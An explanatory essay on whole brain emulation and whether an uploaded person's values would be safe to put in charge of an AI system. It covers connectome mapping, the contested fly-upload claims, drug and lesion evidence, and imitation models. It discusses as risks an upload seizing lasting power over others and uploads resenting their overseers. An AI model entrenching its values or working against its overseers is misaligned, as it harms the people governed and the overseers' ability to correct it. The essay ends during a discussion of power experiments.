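# Whole brain emulation and the risk that an uploaded mind's values are imposed on others

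## What whole brain emulation is

Whole brain emulation means copying the working of a particular person's brain into software, closely enough that the program thinks and acts as that person would. The term also covers the technology for doing this. The emulated person is usually called an upload. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human, a mouse, or even a worm. The idea comes up in AI safety because an upload would start out with a human being's values, and some people have hoped that this would make it a safer basis for advanced AI than a system trained from scratch.

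### Emulation, simulation and imitation

Many programs model brains without emulating them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction between simulation and emulation that two earlier researchers drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation gives those outputs because it runs the same internal causal process, down to some chosen level of detail. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the website LessWrong, compares a weather model with a laptop program that emulates an old games console. The weather model drifts away from the real weather because its steps are coarser than the atmosphere's. The laptop program reproduces the console's logic, so it can run the console's games correctly indefinitely.

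An imitation model is a simulation rather than an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on a person's diary. It can learn the diarist's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

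Brain-computer interfaces also differ from whole brain emulation, because the person's own brain still does the thinking. A company like Neuralink inserts electrodes into living brain tissue to pick up signals, usually from a thousand neurons or fewer. Emulation researchers use similar electrodes, but as measuring instruments.

The phrase "some chosen level of detail" can cover many different standards. In the web edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum of nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), a variety of cell types, and activity on the timescale at which neurons fire. A program could meet this minimum and be unable to learn anything. Maximilian Schons, who led the project, requires more in his own essay, *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), where he says any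 viable emulation must include changes in wiring through experience.

### From thought experiment to research programme

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the best-known early version of the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He imagined a robot surgeon working down through a conscious patient's brain, measuring each layer and writing a program to replace it. The patient can press a button to compare the program with the tissue before the surgeon removes the tissue. Moravec had no engineering plan for this. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, at the University of Oxford, wrote one in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which is the source of the distinction between emulation and simulation above.

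Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field again seventeen years later. They estimate that the rate at which instruments can record data from living neurons has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on fish larvae. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. They chose not to discuss ethics or whether a personality would survive the copying, and the second omission matters a good deal to anyone who wants to put a particular person's values in a machine.

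### Scanning a brain and finding its rules

The first task is to record which neurons in one brain connect to which, and through how many synapses. Neuroscientists call this full wiring diagram a connectome. To map it, they fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so that synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope and dyes can mark proteins that barely show under an electron microscope.

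The second task is to find the rules that determine how a neuron responds to its inputs. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons but not how strong each one is, how long a signal takes to cross, or how the receiving cell responds electrically. Researchers have to get those facts from living tissue, by recording cells at work and switching chosen cells on or off to see what follows. To learn, an emulation also needs update rules, which describe how experience changes the connections.

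Scanning has a large advantage over recording because a team can preserve dead tissue and image it for years. Recording neural activity requires a living animal, and nobody has yet recorded 90% of the neurons of any species at once with single-cell precision. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million cells, sampled about 20 times a second. Schons estimates that a full human recording would have to cover 86 billion cells at 200 samples a second. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn in small animals how function follows from structure, then infer the function of larger brains from their scans. If this plan were applied to a person, the upload would have her wiring, but the rules for how that wiring functions would come largely from other brains.

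### What exists now

The newest map is the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which covers more than 166,000 neurons. Researchers published it on 3 September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A map of a female fruit fly's brain was published in 2024. The other entries below are based on Zanichelli and colleagues and on Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
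|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brains imaged; correction of the tracing still under way in 2025 | single circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete, for both sexes | whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | single regions |
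| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | human-scale test runs with guessed wiring |

The human row can mislead, because neuron count alone is a very poor measure of how close anyone is to an emulation. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

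The fly is a better guide to the state of the art. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain in 2024, and Mineault explains how simple it is. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, and every neuron has the same settings. If A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j inhibits i, then the strength of that connection is g × A_ij, where g is a single number for the entire brain that the team found by trial and error. When the researchers stimulated the sugar-sensing cells, activity spread through the network in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. That is impressive for a model built from a wiring diagram and one adjustable constant. But most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and the model does not learn.

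Results from flies may also make the method look more effective than it would be for humans. Fly brains differ little from one animal to the next, and Mineault notes that wiring drives flies' behaviour, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. An emulation of a person would have to capture mostly what that person has learned.

### The claim of an uploaded fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking, feeding and grooming beside a flickering display of its brain. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that Andregg claimed 91% behavioural accuracy and said his team believed the fly was conscious in a limited way.

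Eon had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body that other researchers had built. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the loop that connects them. When something happens to the body, such as a leg touching sugar, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few neurons that Eon's staff had hand-picked and converts their activity into a command such as walk, turn, groom or feed. Controllers in the body model, which came with the walking and grooming routines built in, carry out the command. The body moves, its sensations change and the loop starts again. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

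Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered with her own demonstration, described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Her team connected a worm's neural wiring to a fly's body and got the fly to walk. They fitted the two together using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The journal eLife has published reviews of the resulting paper, *The digital sphinx*. One reviewer wrote that Brunton's team was right to challenge the claim of uploading, but thought the paper needed more controls, such as shuffling the worm's wiring or swapping in a random network, to test whether the wiring mattered. Another pointed out that worm circuits produce rhythms and that walking is rhythmic, so the worm brain may have contributed to the walking. These objections don't undermine the narrower point that lifelike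 movement is weak evidence about the brain model behind it.

Shiu, an author of the 2025 survey and now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly". According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, wrote that he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

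The male connectome prompted a second round of demonstrations in September, when hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing Doom and Beat Saber. The new map includes the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked and which a real fly needs to turn commands into steps. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one track and could not play others. Mineault judged that "we have not uploaded flies". A human upload would invite a worse version of the same mistake, because a language model could supply fluent speech in the person's style, much as NeuroMechFly supplied the fly's gait.

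### When, and at what cost

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a small brain, a fly's or a fish larva's, in three to eight years. If that works, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about one billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to as late as the end of the century. The figures also assume that prices keep falling. At today's prices for microscopes and storage, his simple extrapolation from the mouse puts the first human wiring diagram alone at around a hundred billion dollars. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, also puts human emulation a few decades away, but this is hardly an independent estimate, because the institute was reporting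 on the same survey and one of the survey's authors works there. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be generic, without any particular person's memories. Copying a specific person is a further step, and none of his dates is for that step.

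Many people who have compared the timelines expect human-level AI to arrive before whole brain emulation. Such AI would speed up emulation research, though perhaps less than expected. Software can trace neurons, but someone still has to fix, slice, stain and image the tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done. For this reason, Schons doubts that gains from AI would multiply across every stage of the research. If he is right, emulation could be the foundation for advanced AI only if developers held back other kinds of AI while they waited for it. Otherwise, powerful AI would already exist when emulation arrived, and emulation might become a component of it.

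### Why anyone would build AI on a person

*Whole brain emulation*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two reasons for the idea's appeal. An upload would probably have motives similar to those of the original brain, and people have long experience of understanding other people. Schons came to the subject hoping to make AI safer, but has since grown less sure that emulation would do so. The profile also describes two risks. Human motives might not survive in a digital environment so unlike anything a human has lived in, and the upload's conduct could then become hard to predict. Or the copying might work and the motives persist, in which case an upload that neither ages nor dies could fix its values in place for a very long time, at worst by ruling everyone else in a stable totalitarian order.

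An example helps to distinguish the two. Suppose a government has an AI system powerful enough to run much of the economy and the public administration, but nobody trusts the system to choose its own aims. People who agree on little else accept one judge's rulings as fair. Near the end of her life, she consents to a brain scan after her death. Engineers build the emulation and install it in the system. The emulated judge decides what to pursue and what to forbid, while the surrounding software gathers facts, drafts plans and carries them out. The public can assess her by thirty years of rulings, but she wrote all of them in a human body, one case at a time, under laws that other people had made and with a higher court able to overturn her.

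## How exact the copy must be

Engineers copying the judge's brain would have to leave things out. They might keep every neuron and synapse but drop the glial cells that surround and feed them, or keep the glia but drop the hormones that reach the brain through the blood. Fidelity is how closely the finished program matches her brain. The word means little unless someone specifies the level of detail and how long the match lasts. A program could match her brain neuron by neuron for ten seconds but bear little resemblance to her after a month.

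Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish fidelity from whether a program counts as an emulation. A program built on the right causal principles can still make predictions that match the living brain poorly. Their scales for rating a model cover, among other things, how much of a personality it reproduces, whether it behaves correctly in unfamiliar situations, and how long it can keep learning, from seconds to years.

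In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Charl Linssen and Randal Koene (2025) define fidelity as how well the model's behaviour corresponds to the original person's, and they propose measuring it with a battery of tests across many skills. They concede that an overall score would be hard to define. They also expect different people and organisations to accept different compromises between quality and cost, so a customer might have to choose among several versions of herself. Tests of skill would suit a customer who wants to keep her memory and wit, but they give much less information about her values.

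### Conduct, values and identity

An upload could act like the judge without sharing her values. A program that had learned her manner and her past rulings might decide every familiar case as she would, yet have no commitment to fairness to guide it in a new one. An upload with a damaged memory might instead forget most of contract law and rule clumsily, but still care about everything she cared about. Testers can observe only an upload's conduct and must infer its values from that. Conduct and values both matter to the risk of imposition, because an upload would harm people through its conduct, and its values largely determine what it will do in a case unlike any that the testers tried.

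It matters enormously to the judge whether her upload would be conscious and would still be her, but it makes little difference to the people she would govern, because an upload that was unconscious or somebody new could still hold office and give orders. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond in exactly the same way, so that her behaviour never changes. If she lost consciousness during the process, it would have to vanish with a single neuron or fade while she went on insisting that all was well, and Chalmers finds both hard to believe. He concludes that a good enough upload would be conscious, though theorists who tie consciousness to living tissue disagree. Even a conscious upload might not be the judge, since a perfect twin would have the same experiences without being her. Chalmers describes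 a man called Dave whose scan leaves his brain intact. The man who gets up afterwards seems to be Dave and the program seems to be a copy, so it is unclear why destroying the brain would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it.

### From milliseconds to weeks

A brain changes on several timescales, and an emulation can get some of them right and others wrong. Signalling is the fastest of these changes. Inputs at a neuron's synapses push its voltage up or down within milliseconds, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and passes a signal on. Physiologists have had good equations for this since the 1950s, but modellers still have to choose how much of the cell to represent. A point-neuron model treats the whole cell as a single unit that adds up its inputs. A compartment model divides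 the cell into sections, each with its own voltage, and needs much more computing power.

Synapses also change in strength for a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds at a time, an effect neuroscientists call short-term plasticity. A synapse that has just passed on a burst of signals may run low on its chemical transmitter and respond weakly to the next one. Other synapses briefly respond more strongly. These effects wear off without changing the synapse permanently.

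Long-term plasticity makes lasting changes over minutes to hours, strengthening some synapses and weakening others. In a common model, the change depends on Δt, the time from the sending neuron's signal to the receiving neuron's. If the sender fires first, Δt is positive and the synapse gains strength by A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊). If the receiver fires first, Δt is negative and the synapse loses A₋ × e^(Δt/τ₋). A₊ and A₋ set how large a change can be, while τ₊ and τ₋, typically a few tens of milliseconds, set how close together the signals must come. A neuron therefore gains influence over the cells it helps to fire. All four constants vary between types of synapse, and chemicals such as dopamine affect whether a change persists.

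Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and prune old ones, and sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect the process. Zanichelli and colleagues use a scale for plasticity that runs from a network with fixed connections to one that grows and prunes its own.

A frozen emulation includes the brain's signalling, and perhaps its short-term plasticity, but none of its slower processes. Suppose the engineers run the judge this way and talk to her for five minutes. She knows the law and remembers her childhood, because years of learning had stored both in the wiring they scanned. She can follow the conversation because activity circulating in the network retains the last few sentences. She may be funny and recognisably herself. But a week later she does not know the engineers, and she has no memory of the case she began hearing on Monday or of the undertaking she gave to one of the parties.

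Some patients with damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, live in a similar way. They can hold a conversation but forget it once their attention moves on. Many of them can still pick up new habits and skills through practice, which a frozen emulation could not do. An upload that cannot learn also cannot slowly come to care about different things, which some might see as an advantage. But it could not follow a trial, let alone run a public administration, unless other software kept notes and reminded it of everything.

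An emulation with slightly wrong update rules would be harder to catch than a frozen one, whose failure any visitor would notice within a day. It would still remember the visitor and learn from the trial, but it would gradually become a different person. How fast this happens depends on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose a synapse changes 10,000 times, and the emulation gets the size of each change wrong by 0.1%. If the errors are random in direction, they grow with the square root of the number of changes and total about a tenth of one ordinary change. If they are all in the same direction, they add up to ten times an ordinary change. Living brains have mechanisms that pull runaway activity back towards its normal range, and these would limit the damage if the engineers had copied them correctly too.

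### Reading rules from dead tissue

To learn an update rule, a researcher needs to see a synapse before and after an experience and know what signals reached it in between. The microscopes that show synapses in full detail work on dead tissue, so they show each synapse only once. From a synapse's size in the image, a researcher can roughly estimate how strong it was at death, but not how much stronger it would have grown after another hour of piano practice.

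Researchers can partly get round this by growing many similar neurons in a dish, stimulating them all in the same way, and preserving some after a minute, some after an hour and some after a day. They then compare the different cells as though they were one cell observed over time. The method yields real information about plasticity, but a rule that fits neurons in a dish may not fit the brain, because a dish has no sleep or hormones and regular electric pulses are not much like the activity in a working brain.

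Existing recordings from living animals are not enough to check whether a model learns over a week as its original would have, even for a fish larva. In the studies that Zanichelli and colleagues collected, whole-brain recordings last minutes to hours, and even the longest recordings in any species cover at most a hundredth of the animal's lifespan. Most methods detect electrical activity, or the calcium that goes with it, and miss most of the chemical signals that influence learning. Researchers seldom have both a wiring diagram and a recording of activity from the same animal.

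The problem would be far worse if every person had her own update rules, the rules by which synapses change. Probably most of what makes the judge different from her neighbour is in the wiring, and their update rules are largely the same. Researchers could then work out the rules once, however hard that is, and apply them to every later scan. But the rules cannot be entirely the same in everyone, because they depend on proteins that vary with people's genes, and drugs that act on those proteins can change a person's behaviour a good deal.

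### What drugs and injuries do to conduct

Nobody can yet build a slightly wrong emulation and see how it behaves. The nearest evidence comes from patients whose brains changed in one respect and stayed much the same in others.

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical that many brain circuits use to regulate movement, motivation and learning. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients with no history of impulse-control disorders develop them on these drugs and begin to gamble compulsively, spend money they don't have, binge on food or pursue sex in ways that alarm their families.

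DOMINION, the largest of these studies, covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers randomly selected patients who had scheduled appointments at specialist clinics and diagnosed the four disorders with a semistructured interview. A drug manufacturer supported the work. When Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues first presented the results, MDedge reported that 17% of patients on agonists had a current disorder, compared with 7% of the others (odds ratio 2.72).

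A survey of this kind examines each patient only once, so it cannot establish that the drug came before the gambling. Doctors may also have given agonists to patients already more prone to it. Studies that follow patients over time help with this. NEJM Journal Watch also describes a French study in which researchers interviewed 411 patients every year for an average of 3.3 years. Among those who had no disorder at the start and took an agonist at some point, 52% developed one. This figure is much higher than DOMINION's partly because it counts anyone who became affected during the study, whereas DOMINION counted people with a disorder on the day of the interview. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports signs of a disorder in 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists in Luxembourg and 6.9% of 217 patients off them. Among 156 patients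 followed for two years, the problem became more frequent in those taking the drugs.

The disease might be part of the cause. The Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found impulse control disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. Among the patients, though, the risk rose with the dose of agonist. Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie (2013), in *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, add that clinicians describe the behaviour as out of character, and that it resolves when patients stop the drug or take less of it. The dose effect and the recovery are hard to explain unless the drug is also a cause.

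It is less clear that the patients' values changed. A man who gambles away his savings may be as opposed to gambling as before but no longer able to act on that belief. The Spanish patients with disorders were also more likely to have had an impulsive personality beforehand, which suggests that the drug can amplify an existing tendency. If an emulated judge stopped exercising restraint, it would matter little to the people living under her whether she still valued it.

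These results are relevant to emulation because the drug affects so little of the brain. An agonist strengthens one family of chemical signals without changing the patient's wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely leave such signals out. Even with a perfect connectome of the judge, an engineer who set dopamine signalling a little too high could produce an upload that takes wild risks with the public finances.

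Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead important for social emotions, provides a more direct test of moral judgement. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients who had suffered this damage on both sides of the brain as adults. The patients' general intelligence was intact, and one had an IQ of 143, but their empathy, embarrassment and guilt were severely impaired in almost every case. The researchers compared them with twelve patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people, and asked everyone a yes-or-no question about what they would do in each of 50 short scenarios.

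The groups gave similar answers to most scenarios, including those with no moral content and dilemmas in which the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. All of them refused to abandon a baby just to escape the burden of raising it. They differed on 13 scenarios in which doing direct, personal harm would save more people, such as smothering one's own baby so that a group of others can live. The odds that a patient with ventromedial damage would say yes to the harm were 4.7 times those of a healthy person and 5.4 times those of a patient with damage elsewhere. With six patients, these estimates are very imprecise, and the comparison with healthy people only just reached statistical significance, but the difference was in the same direction in all 13 scenarios.

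Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew the rules against harming people and the reasons for saving more lives, but lacked the emotional reaction that usually settles a conflict between the two. "Colder" doesn't quite describe them, because in an earlier experiment patients with this kind of damage were unusually quick to reject unfair offers of money, apparently out of anger. Some philosophers would say the patients gave the better answers to the dilemmas, but that doesn't affect whether the copy is faithful, because the judge would have answered differently.

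An upload of the judge with this fault would probably pass most tests people thought to give her. She would know the law, reason well, state her old principles when asked, and condemn every obvious wrong. But she would differ from the original in the hard cases, which were the reason for choosing her. The accepted definitions allow such a fault. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, or 95% in the web edition of their survey. A tenth of the neurons in a human brain is 8.6 billion, easily enough to include the entire ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

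The same study contains evidence that brains tolerate a lot of damage. The twelve patients with lesions elsewhere, chosen because their lesions spared the regions known to matter for emotion, judged the dilemmas just as healthy people did. People also lose large amounts of tissue to strokes, tumours and surgery, and many of them can still think and speak, and still seem to their families to be the same person. Character therefore can't depend on every synapse being exactly right, and a copy with a few per cent of its connections missing at random may well be a good copy.

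I would be wrong, however, to read tolerance of lesions as tolerance of every error.

Random gaps in an upload's wiring are probably less dangerous to its character than a small, uniform error in its chemistry. Gaps are like the damage from a stroke, which destroys some tissue but leaves the rest working by the same biological rules, with months to adapt. An error in the emulation's update rule for one type of synapse is more like a drug that the patient can never stop taking. It would affect every synapse of that type throughout the brain, and the faulty rule would also govern any recovery.

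### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Brains are much easier to scan than to record, so anyone who builds a human emulation will have a detailed map of the brain but too few facts about how its parts behave. The obvious remedy is to let a machine-learning program adjust the unknown quantities until the model works.

A sceptic can answer that this repairs the program but defeats the purpose of building it. People hoped that an upload would be safe because its makers had copied the mechanisms behind a human being's conduct. Where the makers do not know a mechanism, they now train a substitute. Training needs a signal of success, and usefulness is easier to measure than likeness. The makers can see whether the model solved the problem or kept the conversation going, but nobody knows what the judge's hippocampus would have done with the same input. The substitutes will therefore tend to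 be parts that work, whether or not they work as hers did. The finished program might pass for her for half a minute and then diverge, as a learning process that no human ever had takes over from her copied wiring.

Brunton's fly with a worm's wiring shows that this can happen: training for walking produced walking from the wrong animal's nervous system.

The argument is weaker for small parts. If a team trains a model of one type of synapse to predict measurements from living synapses of that type, the training rewards only likeness, not usefulness. The team can also test the model on synapses it left out of the training. A component learned this way may be closer to the biology than a handwritten equation.

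Even so, training for likeness can produce the wrong mechanism. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of ordinary activity are often not enough to determine a model's settings. Suppose the strength of a signal is the number of receptors multiplied by the effect of each, and the recorded strength is 12. A model with three receptors that each have an effect of 4 fits the recording, and so does one with two receptors that each have an effect of 6. If a hormone later disables one receptor, the first model predicts a strength of 8 and the second predicts 6. Experimenters can tell the models apart by disabling a receptor on purpose, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues want many more experiments that interfere with neurons as well as recording them. Ethics committees will allow far fewer of these experiments in people than in flies.

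So the sceptic's case is strongest where a team trains the update rules, or tunes the whole brain at once to perform well, and fairly weak where it trains small parts against direct measurements. Commercial pressure is likely to push teams towards the former. Linssen and Koene hope that competition between providers would deliver high fidelity at low cost, but they also foresee some versions being "cognitively superior" and selling at a premium, which would reward providers for performance rather than likeness to the original.

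This doesn't prove that a patched upload would have bad values, but it removes a reason to expect good ones. Each trained part would make the upload's human origin a little less informative about its values. The developers would have to test what the program cares about, just as they would with a de novo AI.

### Imitation without a brain

An imitation model is the extreme case, because it is built entirely from training, with no data from the brain. Imitation is also the only way anyone can currently try to copy a particular person, so researchers have been able to measure how well it works.

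In the best-known early attempt, from 2024, Joon Sung Park of Stanford University and his colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The participants and their imitations then answered the same questionnaires, including a long-running survey of American social attitudes, and the participants answered them again two weeks later.

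The imitations matched their originals on about 69% of the survey answers, while the participants matched their own earlier answers on about 81%. News reports often called the imitations 85% accurate, which is easy to misunderstand because 85% is the first figure divided by the second. This is a sensible way to score them, since a model shouldn't be expected to match a person's answers more often than she does herself. But imitations given only a person's age, sex, race and politics scored about 71% on the same measure, so the interview added only about 14 points. The imitations did noticeably worse in economic games, where participants divided money or decided whether to trust a stranger, than on the survey.

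In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, ran a larger test. They built "digital twins" of members of a national panel who had already answered hundreds of questions about themselves, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins and compared them across 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.2, so on a typical outcome the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people (0.2 squared). People answer inconsistently, which limits how high the correlation could be, but that limit is well above 0.2.

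The detailed personal data helped the twins rank people relative to one another but did little to help them predict a given person's exact answer. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's, as one would expect if a language model gives a typical response whenever it lacks information about the individual. Newer language models may do better, but no model can recover what a person never mentioned.

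The pattern of errors is a bigger problem than the average error for someone who wants to put the judge's values in charge of a government. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. An imitation of somebody with unusual convictions would probably drift towards the views a language model typically presents as reasonable, while still sounding like that person.

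## Conduct in conditions no human has lived in

Suppose engineers copy a judge's brain perfectly. The upload has all her neurons and synapses and exactly her update rules, and when it starts running it cares about everything she cared about. But it has no body, salary, colleagues or retirement date, all of which she had throughout her thirty years on the bench. Even if she was trustworthy under those conditions, her upload might not be trustworthy without them.

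### The argument from unprecedented conditions

The case for doubting the upload has four steps:

1. People trust the judge mainly on her record, and she made that record in ordinary human conditions.
2. An upload's conditions differ in kind. It has no body, it may run much faster or slower than a brain, it may have to deal with copies of itself, and its owner can switch it off. If it runs a government, it also has vast power.
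3. Conduct depends on conditions as well as on character.
4. The judge's record is therefore weak evidence of what her upload will do.

The conclusion is only about evidence. The upload might behave very well, but nobody would have had good grounds to expect it.

People may trust the judge because they understand her as well as because of her record. They know from their own lives what shame, loyalty and pride are like, so they can guess how she would behave in a situation that is new to her and to them. Voters do this whenever they elect somebody who has never held office. This kind of understanding gets less reliable as the conditions get stranger, because a voter can imagine chairing a cabinet meeting but nobody has much idea how it would feel to be outvoted by forty copies of oneself.

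The claim that an upload's conditions differ in kind is easier to attack, because engineers could remove many of the differences. They could give the upload a virtual body and a virtual courthouse, run it at natural speed and make only one. At first, cost would also limit its speed and the number of copies. Rough estimates based on today's chips suggest that a human emulation would need tens of thousands of them, cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour and run at most about five times as fast as a brain. By contrast, AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* says an emulation might run thousands of times faster than a person. If a colleague took a minute to reply, an upload running at a thousand times natural speed would wait almost 17 hours of subjective time, while one running at five times natural speed would wait five minutes. But engineers can't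 remove the upload's power and still use the upload to govern. Even in a virtual courthouse, the emulated judge would not grow old or answer to a higher court.

Conduct depends on conditions, sometimes much more than experts expect. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told ordinary men to give a stranger what he presented as increasingly severe electric shocks. Psychiatrists predicted that about one person in a thousand would go to the highest voltage, but in the best-known version of the experiment 26 of 40 did. Later researchers have questioned how many of the men believed the shocks were real, but even a much lower figure would be far above the forecast. The 14 men who stopped may be evidence that character matters too, but nobody knew beforehand which men they would be, which makes it difficult to choose someone like them to upload.

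The judge's thirty years of fair rulings are weak evidence of how her upload would behave, but they make it unlikely that she enjoys cruelty or takes bribes, and those traits would be dangerous in any conditions. How much to trust her upload depends on how far human conduct shifts as conditions become more like an upload's. Psychologists have studied a few conditions that go a small way in that direction.

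### Isolation and confinement

An upload that ran much faster than everyone else, or whose owner restricted its contacts, would spend long periods effectively alone. Antarctic crews experience a mild version of this when they spend the winter in darkness with the same few people and usually no way to leave. In the 1990s, Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues interviewed 313 men and women at two American stations at the end of the winter. They diagnosed a psychiatric disorder in only about 5% of them, although the stations had screened the crews first.

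In 2010 and 2011 six men lived for 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, in an experiment called Mars-500. Mathias Basner and colleagues found that two of them showed no sign of distress at any point, while another reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. Two men accounted for 85% of the reported conflicts, and the crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as with each other. Six people are far too few to estimate how common any of this is, but these six reacted very differently even though the organisers had chosen them all for a long confinement. The conflicts with mission control may also be relevant to uploads, because an upload's owner would be in much the same position as mission control.

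Solitary confinement is harsher, and the evidence on it conflicts. Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay in California. Large majorities reported anxiety and obsessive thinking, and about 40% reported hallucinations, but he had no comparison group. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed 247 men in Colorado prisons for a year and found that those in isolation did not, on average, deteriorate more than the others. Critics replied that the prisoners had reasons to hide their symptoms and that some of the comparison group had also spent time in isolation. Fatos Kaba and colleagues examined 244,699 admissions to New York City's jails. The 7% that included any solitary confinement accounted for 53% of the acts of self-harm. Some of those inmates were probably in distress already, and some may have hurt themselves to get out of solitary.

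The nearest human case to losing a body is locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is conscious but almost completely paralysed. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed members of a French patients' association, and of the 65 whose answers they could use, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Patients who were coping may have been more willing to answer. Unlike a bodiless upload, the patients also still had bodies that could feel hunger and pain.

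AISafety.info also raises the worry that a mind with greatly increased abilities might break down, on the grounds that very intelligent people have a higher risk of psychological disorders. This is a poor reason for the worry. The best-known evidence for it comes from a survey of Mensa members, who chose to join a club for the intelligent and so may not be typical of intelligent people. A much larger study of British volunteers found no such increase.

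These researchers all measured mood, sleep or symptoms, but hardly any measured values. A man who is depressed and quarrelsome after a year in a mock spacecraft normally has the same moral convictions as before. The isolation studies therefore give reason to expect that some uploads would suffer and resent their overseers, and that screening would miss some of them. They provide little evidence about whether a fair judge would stop being fair.

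### Experiments on power

The evidence on power is more direct, because researchers have given people power at random and watched what they did with it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 Swiss business students and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to split points worth real money. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up some points to make the shares equal, or take an extra 50 points at a cost of 60 to the followers. To vary power, the researchers gave some leaders three followers instead of one, and gave some a fourth option, which took 180 points from the followers and gave the leader 150. The least powerful leaders had a 39% chance of enriching themselves at their followers' expense, compared with 78% for the most powerful.

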